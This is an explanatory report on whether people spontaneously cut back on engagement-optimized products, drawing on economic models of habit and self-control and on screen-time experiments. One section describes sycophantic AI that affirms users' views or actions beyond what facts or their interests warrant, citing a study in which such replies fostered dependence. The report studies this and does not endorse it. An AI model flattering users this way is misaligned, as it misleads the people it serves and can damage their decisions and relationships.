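# Do People Correct for Engagement-Optimized Technology on Their Own? Evidence from Social Media, Tobacco, Food and AI Companions

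## What would count as people correcting for engagement-optimized technology

Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to raise measured use, such as time spent, return visits or approval ratings. Social media feeds are the familiar example, and chatbots that flatter users or keep them company are a newer one. Critics of these products often assume that users cannot resist them without help. A more hopeful view is that people learn from experience. They lose time to a product, grow wary of it and warn their children, and after some years it has much less influence on them, with or without new laws.

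In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010), the essayist and startup investor Paul Graham takes the hopeful view that societies "eventually develop antibodies to addictive new things." His example is smoking, which spread like an infection through a population with no previous exposure, until even his parents, who did not smoke, kept ashtrays for their guests. Customs changed as knowledge of the dangers spread. Over roughly the twenty years before the essay, smoking went from something film stars did in publicity photographs to something small huddles of people did outside office doors. Graham grants that legislation was responsible for much of this change, but he argues that the laws could not have passed before customs changed.

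The essay as a whole is more pessimistic than that line. The change took "on the order of 100 years," and Graham expected technology to produce new addictions at an increasing rate, because the same process that concentrates opium into heroin also improves solar cells. He thought that unless customs adapt fast enough to keep up, people will be less and less able to rely on them, and each person will have to work out alone what to avoid. Being suspicious of new things won't be enough either, because existing products can become more addictive while people are using them, as he says happened to him with the internet.

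A person can accept that antibodies form without accepting that they may form too late. Scott Berkun, in a reply also titled *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, objected that some customs change fast, and argued that the grocery chain Whole Foods had made vegetarian eating in the United States far easier within ten years. The example is odd because it shows a shop making a good habit easier rather than a public learning to refuse a bad one, but it does suggest that customs can change in less than a century. India Today NE's *Humans adapt away from bad equilibria*, an opinion piece from January 2026, is also optimistic and argues that people are already quietly adapting to the outrage and impulse buying of social media. These writers argue from examples, which are easy to find on either side. A test needs a clearer idea of what people face and what would count as correcting for it.

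### A feed that ranks by watch time

YouTube once designed its suggestions to drive views, which rewarded videos whose thumbnails attracted clicks. In 2012 it began to favor videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including time spent on later videos, according to YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The company summed up the early results as "less clicking, more watching." A 2016 paper on the system, quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), describes the ranking score as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression," where an impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail to a viewer.

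In an invented example, a viewer has a 10% chance of clicking on one video and would then watch for two minutes, so its expected watch time is 0.10 × 2, or 0.2 minutes per impression. A second video has only a 4% chance of a click but would hold the viewer for ten minutes, so its expected watch time is 0.4 minutes and it ranks higher. The calculation does not include whether the viewer will be glad afterwards to have spent the ten minutes.

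Engineers then improve the ranking by testing changes on users. *MISS* (2025) describes a new way of picking candidate videos for the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. In a seven-day test on 5% of users, it raised time in the app by 0.212% per user. For someone who spends an hour a day there, that is under eight seconds, too little to notice, but a hundred such gains would add about 24% if they lasted and compounded. The platform can also learn from far more people than a user trying to resist it, who has only their own experience. *GoalRank* (2025) reports trials on a short-video platform with more than half a billion daily users, where the system chooses six videos to show from 120 candidates. The platform splits its traffic into eight groups of tens of millions of people, runs each comparison for at least two weeks, and treats time in the app as a key indicator.

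Heavy use isn't bad in itself, since people often spend time on things because they like them. But engagement measures don't separate this kind of use from other kinds. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger or watch a video out of temptation. YouTube acknowledged the problem in 2021, when it published an account by one of the builders of its recommendation system, who admitted to having "stayed up late, watching random videos" when there were better things to do. The company now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime," and trains a model to predict the ratings of everyone who did not answer. YouTube's current help page lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals. A feed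 in 2026 is therefore optimized for more than time spent, though time spent still counts.

### AI that flatters and AI that keeps company

Sycophantic AI affirms users' views or actions more than the facts or their interests warrant. In a simple case, a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the chatbot agrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a form that is harder to detect. For example, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model answers, "You did what's right for you." This reply flatters the user even though it contradicts them, and users can't look up whether it was warranted. Participants in the experiments preferred the affirming replies and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trains a model to get high ratings can therefore make it sycophantic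 without intending to.

Companion AI is any AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. Other definitions are narrower. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines it by the social companionship it offers, and *A Life of Its Own* (2026) by its relational purpose. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice-command speakers.

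Whether companion AI is defined by product or by use affects how many people count as having quit. *Digital Companionship* (2025) cites research in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated the general-purpose assistant as a social and emotional companion. Someone who deletes Replika, an app sold as an emotional companion, and takes the same late-night conversations to ChatGPT has quit only under the product definition. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) acknowledges the broad usage but examines only apps that market themselves as companions, which suits a study of app design but is a poor way to measure whether people have quit. The definition by use is also the one that matters if the pull comes from the relationship, as Pataranutaporn and Mahari warn in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*.

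### Who does the correcting

People can correct individually by changing their own habits, through the market by switching to rival products, or collectively through shared norms or laws. Spontaneous correction is a lasting fall in unwanted use, or a move to better products, that no law, tax, payment or experimenter caused. Individual and market changes can meet this definition, as can shared norms, such as a circle of friends no longer bringing phones to dinner. Laws, such as a ban on phones in classrooms, do not.

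Graham's example of cigarettes is a borderline case. If he is right that customs made the laws possible, some of the laws' effect is due to customs, but we can't tell how much from a falling smoking rate alone.

A smaller difficulty is how to count people who use tools to change their behavior. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *GTFO of the social internet before you can't* described clicking a YouTube link by instinct and being stopped by LeechBlock, a browser plugin they had installed to cut down on YouTube. Economists call such a tool a commitment device, because people use it to restrict their own later choices. Nobody made this reader install it, so the change was spontaneous, but it relied on a tool, and the reader evidently still had the reflex. If a researcher had supplied the plugin, the result would show what people can do with help, but not whether they would have looked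 for that help themselves.

Markets correct poorly when a product's value depends on who else uses it. Unlike a customer who switches toothpaste, someone who leaves a social network leaves their contacts behind. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025), a study of academics who moved from Twitter to its rival Bluesky, notes that large coordinated switches are rare for this reason, and that many people stay on both platforms.

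In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give up the app for four weeks while their peers kept using it, but they would have paid $24 on average to have all the participants at their university, themselves included, go without it. This is a collective trap, in which people keep using a product because others do, though they would prefer that nobody used it. Because quitting alone is a loss for someone in the trap, their continued use shouldn't be read as a failure to learn, and they may have understood the product perfectly well.

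### The five links of individual correction

To correct alone, a person must notice a harm, trace it to the product, want to change, act, and keep to the change. A hypothetical viewer might stay up late watching random videos, as YouTube's own engineer does, and do so three nights a week.

Viewers may never notice that a feed is making them tired, because the tiredness comes the next day and builds up through a few minutes of lost sleep at a time. Those who do notice they are tired may blame work or their mattress. When a feed gets better at holding people by a few seconds at a time, there is no clear date when the problem began.

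Other viewers know exactly why they are tired and think the videos are worth it. The chain stops there too, but it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. If they have weighed the tiredness and still prefer the videos, they have nothing to correct, and a test that counted them as failures would be circular. Graham distinguishes between the things we want and the things we "want to want." The viewers who matter for the question are those who want more video at midnight but would like to want less.

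Such a viewer resolves to stop after one video, but autoplay starts the next before they can decide whether to watch it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which models a user with an impulsive and a reflective way of choosing, treats this as a plausible design for a platform that maximizes engagement, because forcing the user to choose might break the impulsive mode. Even a viewer who does stop has corrected little if they start again during a bad week or move to another app, for example by deleting YouTube in March and staying up until 1 a.m. on TikTok in April.

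If four in five viewers got past each of the five links, only about a third would get past all of them (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The four-in-five figure is invented, but the calculation shows why evidence about one link should not be taken as evidence about the whole chain. A survey in which most people say they want to cut down is evidence only up to the third link. With sycophantic AI, the chain may fail at the first link, because someone whom a chatbot has assured that they were right in a quarrel may lose a friend over it and never suspect the advice.

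### Other reasons why use might fall

A fall in use does not by itself show that people have corrected for a technology. In *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention* (2018), Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, describes the rise and decline of FarmVille, a game whose players often asked their friends for help with their virtual cows. The share price of its maker, Zynga, collapsed in 2012 and had not recovered when he wrote. Doctorow interprets the game's decline as a sign of resistance, arguing that most players became less responsive to its techniques after repeated exposure.

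Boredom would also explain FarmVille's decline. Doctorow says that slot machines go, for most people, from irresistible to "terribly boring," and that he lost interest in another game after half a day. Players who had learned to resist should be harder to hook with the next game of the same kind than players who had only become bored, but FarmVille's decline alone can't show which kind left. In Doctorow's slot machine example, a small minority never adapts, and the industry can live off what that minority spends, so a product can lose most of its users and still do its worst harm.

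Use of an app may also fall because people switch to another product. Researchers can check for this only by measuring total use across products, since one app's records look the same whether people switched or cut back. Or people may leave because the product got worse, with more advertisements or fewer friends posting. Regulation may also reduce use. Comparing places with and without a new rule helps isolate its effect, but the comparison is less informative if a company redesigns its product everywhere to satisfy one government.

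Sometimes one measure of use falls even though people aren't cutting back. When YouTube began using watch time in its recommendations, views immediately dropped by 20%, but according to the company, the time people spent watching went up. An outsider who tracked only views might have concluded that people were losing interest in the site.

Experiments avoid some of these confusions by comparing randomly chosen groups. Researchers often report the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would raise a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 would raise them to about the 69th.

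## What economic models of habit and self-control predict

Someone who watches videos for four hours every night may not be making a mistake. Becker and Murphy (1988) claimed in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that "addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational." Rational here means that a person looks ahead, weighs the later effects of each use and follows a consistent plan. The plan may still look terrible to others, because the theory allows a person to care very little about the future.

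### A stock of past use

In Becker and Murphy's theory, each use adds to a stock of past use, which fades with time. A larger stock makes the next use more attractive, which economists call habit formation. If the product is harmful, a larger stock also lowers the user's well-being. A far-sighted user takes this future harm into account when deciding how much to use. Even with a free video app, they weigh the enjoyment of watching against tomorrow's tiredness and a stronger habit.

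In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002), tomorrow's habit stock equals today's use plus a fixed share of today's stock. If 90% of the stock carries over each day and someone uses the product once a day, the stock climbs toward 10. After seven days without use, it falls from 10 to about 4.8.

In Becker and Murphy's model, a strong enough habit has a tipping point. A user below it gradually stops, while a user above it increases to a high level and may stay there. A temporary shock can therefore have permanent effects. For example, a soldier who starts taking heroin under the stress of war may develop a strong enough habit to continue at home, although most American veterans who used drugs in Vietnam stopped. The theory also explains why people end strong addictions abruptly. Someone who expects to use very little next month has little reason to keep the habit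 going today.

Even failed attempts to quit fit the theory, since a rational smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, before finding a method they can bear. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs by enough.

So neither heavy use nor repeated failed resolutions prove that a person has made a mistake. The theory also implies that governments should regulate addictive products only because of the harm that users do to others. Gruber and Köszegi set out this implication in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* before challenging it.

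Gruber and Köszegi found that smokers look ahead. Cigarette consumption fell after American states passed tax increases, before the increases took effect. But smokers also underestimate how hard quitting will be, and they look for devices to control themselves, which the user in Becker and Murphy's model would never need. So people can look ahead and still have a self-control problem. It is hard to tell the two theories apart with the usual tests because, as O'Donoghue and Rabin show, a model with self-control problems makes many of the same predictions about when people will use more or less.

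### Why tomorrow's plan fails tomorrow

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that nearly everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that most people would put the work off when April 1 came.

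The standard formula for a person's view of their own future is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is well-being today, u₁ is well-being tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary patience, which shrinks each further day by the same proportion. The factor β applies equally to everything after today. If β is 1, the person has no present bias and sticks to their plans. If β is below 1, today gets special treatment, and "today" keeps moving. The economists Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to study how one generation treats the next, and David Laibson applied it to self-control in the 1990s.

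Suppose an evening of videos gives a viewer 10 units of pleasure now and 12 units of tiredness the next day, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Tonight the viewer counts the tiredness as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so watching brings a gain of 10 − 8.4 = 1.6, and they watch. When they plan for tomorrow night, they discount the pleasure as well as the tiredness. Watching then is worth 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4, so they plan to abstain. When tomorrow night comes, the gain from watching is 1.6 again, and they watch. Someone who surveyed this viewer every day would record a firm intention to cut down each time, while the app would log a session every night.

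A naive user doesn't foresee this and expects to follow each new plan, while an aware user knows they will make the same decision tomorrow as today. In this example, awareness alone doesn't change behavior, because watching tonight is worth 1.6 whatever happens tomorrow. But the aware user would give up as much as 1.4 units today for a commitment device that blocked tomorrow's session, while the naive user would give up nothing because they already expect to abstain.

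Anyone who installs a blocker such as LeechBlock is therefore at least partly aware. To work, the blocker must also be hard enough to switch off. In the example, switching it off must cause the viewer more than 1.6 units of bother, and a single tap probably isn't enough.

People who don't know they need a commitment device may still get one from someone else. *Doing It Now or Later* deals only with people acting alone, but *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) considers employers who want a good reputation and therefore set incentives that keep naive workers from procrastinating. A company that earns money from viewing time has less reason to do the same for its viewers.

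Awareness of a self-control problem can make matters worse. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a person has a coupon for one film, and the cinema will show films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units on four successive Saturdays. The person counts future pleasure at half its value. A naive person plans to wait for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 now is worth more than half of 13. An aware person foresees giving in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would choose 5 now over half of 8. They foresee that too, so on the first Saturday they choose 3 now over half of 5 and see the worst film.

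### What a week off can do

Breaks from a product matter more once the example includes habit. Suppose each day off lowers the pull of the videos by 0.25. The pull is what the viewer gains tonight by watching rather than not watching, including both pleasure and relief from missing the videos. After six days off, the pull has fallen from 10 to 8.5, which is still more than the 8.4 the viewer assigns to tomorrow's tiredness. After seven days it is 8.25, so the viewer abstains without help, and each further day off makes abstaining easier.

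A holiday without a phone signal could therefore end a habit that the viewer had meant to break for years. Meaning to stop is not enough in this example because the viewer still prefers watching on each of the first seven evenings, by 1.6 on the first and by 0.1 on the seventh. Without habit formation, the viewer would start again on the first night home. The seven-day figure is invented, and in the models a stock usually fades fastest at first instead of in equal steps. But the example shows why a short break can fail when a slightly longer one would succeed.

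It also shows why people relapse. When the pull is 8.25, a bad day that adds 0.5 is enough to bring the viewer back for an evening. If that evening restores 0.25 of the habit, the pull the next day is 8.5, and the viewer watches again even though the bad day is over. After fourteen days off, the pull would be 6.5, and the same bad day would raise it only to 7, too low to bring the viewer back.

Some pull may remain even after a long break, because videos also appeal to people with no habit. If the pull can't fall below 9, no break will be long enough. A platform that makes its feed more appealing while the viewer is away raises this minimum.

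*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) combines habit and temptation in a model of smartphone use. Each makes the other worse, because an extra half hour of use tonight increases the desire to use the phone tomorrow. The paper estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use in its sample. The model also allows for people who know that habits form but ignore this when deciding how much to use their phones. Such a person could forecast their own use correctly in a survey and still do nothing about it.

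### Starting, and putting off quitting

Naive users often suffer most from believing they will quit soon. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, using a product for the first time brings 8 units of pleasure, perhaps because the person is young and their friends are doing it. After that, continuing brings 2 units of displeasure per period, while quitting brings 12 units of displeasure once. The person's β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, so they count anything in the next period at 0.45 of its value.

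The naive person expects to use the product once and then quit. They count the loss from quitting as 0.45 × 12 = 5.4, which is less than 8, so they start. In the next period, quitting would mean a loss of the full 12, while continuing for one more period and then quitting seems to mean a loss of only 2 + 5.4 = 7.4. They put off quitting, and they do so again in every later period because the same calculation applies.

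An aware person with the same preferences never starts. They know they would never quit, and that losing 2 units per period forever amounts to 20 units when δ is 0.9. Seen from the first period, that loss is 0.45 × 20 = 9 units, which is more than 8.

O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that, in realistic conditions, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addictions only when people are partly unaware of those problems. People who are aware of them can still come to harm if they think addiction is inevitable, because they may decide that they might as well start now. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is less likely with products whose appeal fades with age, because a young person who abstains can expect to avoid addiction later too.

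How naive real users are is an empirical question. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019) uses a field experiment to estimate smokers' present bias and their mistaken beliefs about it.

### A platform that learns from what people do

The models so far treat the product as fixed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan add a platform that adjusts its content by observing its users. They assume the platform wants to make users happy but can measure only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, though the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

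The user's reflective self decides whether to visit, and after a while it wants to stop. The impulsive self may then take one more item anyway. The probability that it does is the content's "moreishness". Every item takes time that the user could have spent on something else.

In a hypothetical case, a viewer wants five videos on average, each worth 2 units. Every video, wanted or not, takes time worth 1 unit, so the wanted videos bring a net benefit of 5 units. If moreishness is p, the viewer also watches p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average and loses 1 unit on each.

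| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted videos | Average session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 videos | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 videos | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 videos | 1 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 if the viewer visited | none, because the viewer stays away | 0 |

The growth from five videos to nine looks like success to the platform, and better videos could have produced the same growth. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.83, where the viewer gets no net benefit. The authors prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest at the point of zero net benefit. If the platform raises moreishness slightly further, the viewer quits altogether, and the company sees one of its most engaged users leave suddenly for no obvious reason.

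This is a kind of spontaneous correction, but it comes late and all at once. Until then, the platform can take away nearly all the benefit of using it without losing the user. The model also assumes that the reflective self correctly estimates what a visit is worth. If p were 0.9 but the viewer believed it was 0.5, they would expect a net benefit of 4 from each visit, get a net loss of 4, and keep coming back until they corrected their estimate.

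Some moreish videos, the ones that are harder to stop watching, are also more enjoyable. For these videos, longer sessions and happier users go together up to a point. Content that is valuable but not very moreish carries less risk, and the authors compare it to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

The model also shows how a reminder to take a break could help. Suppose the platform replaces one video in five with a reminder that has no value and no moreishness, and that leaves the viewer's wish for more videos unchanged. When p for the videos is 0.8, the viewer's net benefit rises from 1 to about 2, but the average session falls from nine items to about eight, so an engineer who judged the change by session length would reject it.

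### Using a product because others do

People can also get stuck using a product without making an error or lacking self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) note in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that a popular product can harm people who don't use it, for example by leaving them out of their friends' conversations. Economists usually measure what a product is worth to someone by asking how much they would need to be paid to give it up while others keep it. This measure counts escape from exclusion as a benefit, even though the product caused the exclusion.

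Suppose everyone in a group uses an app and each is 2 units worse off than if it didn't exist, while anyone who quit alone would be 5 units worse off on the same measure. Each member gains 3 units by staying, so nobody leaves, even though they would all be better off without the app. The TikTok users who would have paid to have everyone quit seem to be in this position. Becker and Murphy argued that addicts would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using the product. In a collective trap, this holds if only one person is stopped, but stopping everyone would leave the whole group better off.

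This differs from the ordinary advantage of a popular network, where more users make the product better. It also gives companies a reason to make life worse for people who don't buy. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles in which iPhones display texts from other phones. If teenagers look down on green bubbles, the bubbles can increase iPhone sales without making the iPhone any better.

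A group can quit an app without a law if enough people leave together. Suppose users still lose 2 units, while people who quit lose 5 units multiplied by the share of their friends who still use the app. Once that share falls below 40%, everyone who remains is better off leaving. If only close friends matter, an agreement among a dozen of them might be enough.

### When the models predict correction

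In these models, users are more likely to correct on their own when the harms are prompt and easy to see, they know their own weaknesses, they have good alternatives, they can leave easily, and their choices depend little on what others do. They don't always need all of these conditions.

Even naive users respond to harm that comes promptly. If the 12 units of tiredness came on the same evening as the 10 units of pleasure, the viewer would stop at once. It matters just as much that users notice the harm. A viewer who noticed only half of the tiredness would count it as 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 units, and would need twenty-four days off instead of seven before abstaining without help. Users of sycophantic AI may notice none of the harm.

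Awareness helps mainly when people can act on it, by using a commitment device or by never starting. Better alternatives can help even without awareness. If the viewer finds something to do in the evening that is 2 units better than their usual alternative to the videos, the pull of the videos falls from 10 to 8, which is below 8.4. But if the new activity is another feed, the viewer may only have replaced one problem with another.

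Making it easier to quit can help the naive person who keeps putting it off. They lose 2 units in each period they continue, and they count the loss from quitting next period at 0.45 of its value. They would quit immediately if they lost less than about 3.6 units by quitting, instead of 12. A service could reduce this loss by letting people take their contacts and history with them.

But people may stay in a collective trap even if they see the costs clearly, have no trouble with self-control and could delete the app in a minute. In the example, each of them would lose 3 units by leaving while the others stayed.

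## Experiments that help people limit their own use

Allcott and colleagues tested the ideas of habit and self-control by tracking the phone use of about 2,000 American adults from March to July 2020. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 minutes on these six.

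### A payment and a limit

The researchers paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants to cut down for three weeks. Participants earned $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average, up to $150, which is $2.50 for each hour avoided. Their use of the six apps fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with people who weren't offered the money. Since $2.50 an hour was enough to make them give up that time, much of it can't have been worth a great deal to them.

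In the three weeks after the payment ended, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. Habit formation would produce this pattern. But by then nearly four-fifths of the initial reduction had disappeared, so for most people three weeks of much lower use did not end the habit.

The researchers also let 60% of participants, again chosen at random, set daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could then extend the limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and one group could not extend it.

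Participants weren't paid to use the limits, but 89% of those with access set limits that would have restricted their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the experiment, 78% still had limits that strict. Over 12 weeks, use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About 12 of those minutes moved to other apps, so total phone time fell by only about ten minutes. The payment caused no measurable shift to other apps, and it isn't clear why its effect differed from that of the limits.

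The payment raised a measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Few people would notice a change that small in their own lives. The effect of the limits was half as large, and too small to distinguish from zero.

### From 16% to 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, which is about twice the measured effect of the limits. The estimate is larger because it also includes the habit that overuse builds up. In the first three weeks, the limits lowered use by 24.3 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed the self-control problem completely, so they treat 24.3 minutes as the problem's immediate effect on use.

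The payment shows how strong the habit is. Use fell by 56 minutes while the payment lasted and was 19 minutes lower in the next three weeks, so each minute avoided in one period led to about 0.34 fewer minutes in the next. From the later fall to 12 minutes, the authors calculate that about 30% of the habit stock survives from one three-week period to the next. If someone permanently uses the apps one minute less, the weaker habit therefore removes a further

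0.34 + 0.34 × 0.30 + 0.34 × 0.30² + … ≈ 0.49 minutes.

That 0.49-minute reduction also weakens the habit, which reduces use further, and so on. In total, removing the self-control problem reduces use by 24.3 / (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

The 31% estimate may be too low, because people often extended their limits, so some of the self-control problem probably remained. Most of the paper's alternative calculations give larger figures. But with the same numbers, the model also predicts that the effect of the limits would grow as the habit weakened, reaching about 41 minutes a day in the last three weeks. The actual reduction shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The 31% is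 therefore less certain than the 16%, which they measured directly.

The average also covers very different people, some of whom have little to correct. In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

### What people knew about themselves

Participants understood their habits well when asked about them. They predicted that the payment would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and that part of the reduction would last after the payment ended.

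Participants hardly acted on this knowledge. The researchers had announced the payment three weeks in advance, so anyone who took the habit into account had a reason to cut down early and make the paid weeks easier. But participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for someone who fully considers the habit. Telling people that an app is habit-forming may therefore change little, because many already know.

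Most participants were also aware of their self-control problems. People with access to the limits were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep them for three more weeks, and 58% would give up some money, which someone wholly unaware of such problems would not do. But participants still underestimated their own temptation, by about a quarter according to the paper's estimate. Those with neither the payment nor the limits used the apps about six minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use.

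### Why they had not cut back already

Before the experiment, about 57% of participants said they used their phones too much, and on average these people wanted to cut their use by 34%. Yet only about 5% of the people who took the first survey already had an app for limiting phone use.

The people who received neither the payment nor the limits are the best guide to what happens without help. Their use stayed fairly steady, even though Phone Dashboard showed them their screen time and the surveys asked how much they would ideally use their phones. So over three months, information and a wish to cut down were not enough to produce much change. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a 2026 review of 32 studies, found that researchers still test self-monitoring more often than any other strategy. Ten of the studies included it, compared with five for tools that make an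 app slower or harder to open.

One reason people had not looked for help may be that each had little to gain. Allcott and colleagues estimated the loss from overuse at about 22 cents per person per day, under simplifying assumptions. That adds up to about $20 billion a year across American social media users, but one person might not spend an evening comparing apps to avoid losing 22 cents a day.

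The experiment may also miss some spontaneous correction. The researchers excluded the 5% who had already started using a limiting app on their own. Others may have deleted an app or started leaving their phone in another room, but the researchers would not learn this from a question about limiting apps.

But the share of people who would use limits in ordinary life is probably far below 89%. The surveys guided participants through choosing their ideal screen time and setting limits to match, and the authors expect that only offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The participants were also the few who answered an advertisement, installed a tracking app and finished a long study. They were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults overall, though adjusting for these differences makes the estimated self-control problem larger.

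Another limitation is that the study began in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, which 88% of participants said had increased their phone use. The six apps did not include TikTok, and short videos have spread across social media since then. If these videos are harder to stop watching, the 2020 figures may understate the problem in 2026. The study also included nobody under 18.

### A six-second wait

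A less restrictive tool leaves every app available but adds a delay before it opens. For example, when someone tries to open Instagram, the app one sec shows a breathing animation for a few seconds, then lets them choose whether to continue.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 people for six weeks and found that they backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app. By the end they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together these changes reduced openings by 57%. The study compared people with their own first week, and people who have just installed an app like one sec are likely to be unusually motivated. Riedel developed one sec. In a separate online experiment on its features with 500 people, the option to back out had the strongest effect and the delay also helped, but a message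 encouraging people to think about their choice did not.

Teenagers in Denmark tried one sec at the request of researchers instead of seeking it out. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports the results for 269 people aged 13 to 17, in a trial that Grüning and Riedel helped to run. After two weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions for four weeks:

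| What the app did | Change in daily social media use |
|---|---|
| Imposed a six-second wait at each opening | −36% |
| Asked at each opening how long the user planned to stay, with a reminder when the time was up | −31% |
| Asked at every fifth opening why the user was there and how they felt | Little change |

Every group had some version of the tool, so the percentages compare teenagers with their own earlier use. But the group that answered questions at every fifth opening changed little, which suggests that neither the season nor knowing that researchers were watching caused the large falls in the other two groups. The questions may have had little effect because they came so rarely. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) reports that another app, MindPhone, which asks users about their intentions when they unlock their phones,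 reduced habitual use over 14 days.

The teenagers opened social media a median of 50 times a day, so waiting six seconds each time would take five minutes in total. Someone who began at three hours a day would have saved about 65 minutes. The wait cut visits by 59% but made the average visit 40% longer, so it seems to have worked mainly by preventing brief checks. Satisfaction with social media did not fall, and well-being did not improve.

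The researchers recruited 400 teenagers, of whom 312 got the app working, and another 43 were lost to technical problems. Only 8.2% of participants dropped out during the trial, perhaps partly because those who finished received a gift card worth about €54. The reductions held steady for the four weeks, but the researchers did not follow the teenagers after that.

*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of 1,039 people who had chosen to use one sec and had used it for an average of 13.4 weeks. Their attempts to open the apps they had chosen to limit fell quickly at first and then leveled off. Users backed out of 33% of attempts overall, but that share fell over time. This decline could mean that the remaining visits were more deliberate, as the authors think and some users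 said. It could also mean that the delay became less effective, as it did for another user who said they had "gotten used to the waiting."

About 27% of these users had at least one gap of two days or more in their records, which the researchers interpret as a break from the tool. Attempts to open apps rose just before a gap and were high again just after it, but then fell quickly. This suggests that many users had not lost the habit and still needed the tool. The records probably overstate how well one sec works over the long term, because the researchers recruited people through a banner inside the app, and anyone who had already deleted it could not take part.

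### Two weeks without mobile internet

Stricter tools can reduce use more, but people find them harder to keep using. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues asked 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. Everyone had agreed to the block, but only 266 set up the blocking app, and only 119, about a quarter of the original group, kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. About two-thirds completed all three surveys.

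The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to start at once and the other half to wait two weeks. Average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161 in the group that started at once, but by only 14 minutes in the other group while it waited. Two weeks after the block ended, the first group's average had risen to 265 minutes, which reversed about two-thirds of the fall but was still 49 minutes below the starting level.

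Mental health and well-being improved during the block and were still better two weeks afterwards. People also did better on a computer test of attention, and their expectations are less likely to explain that improvement than a change in how they said they felt. But the main results include only people who completed all the surveys. They had better mental health and attention at the start than those who dropped out, so the results may not apply to people who dropped out.

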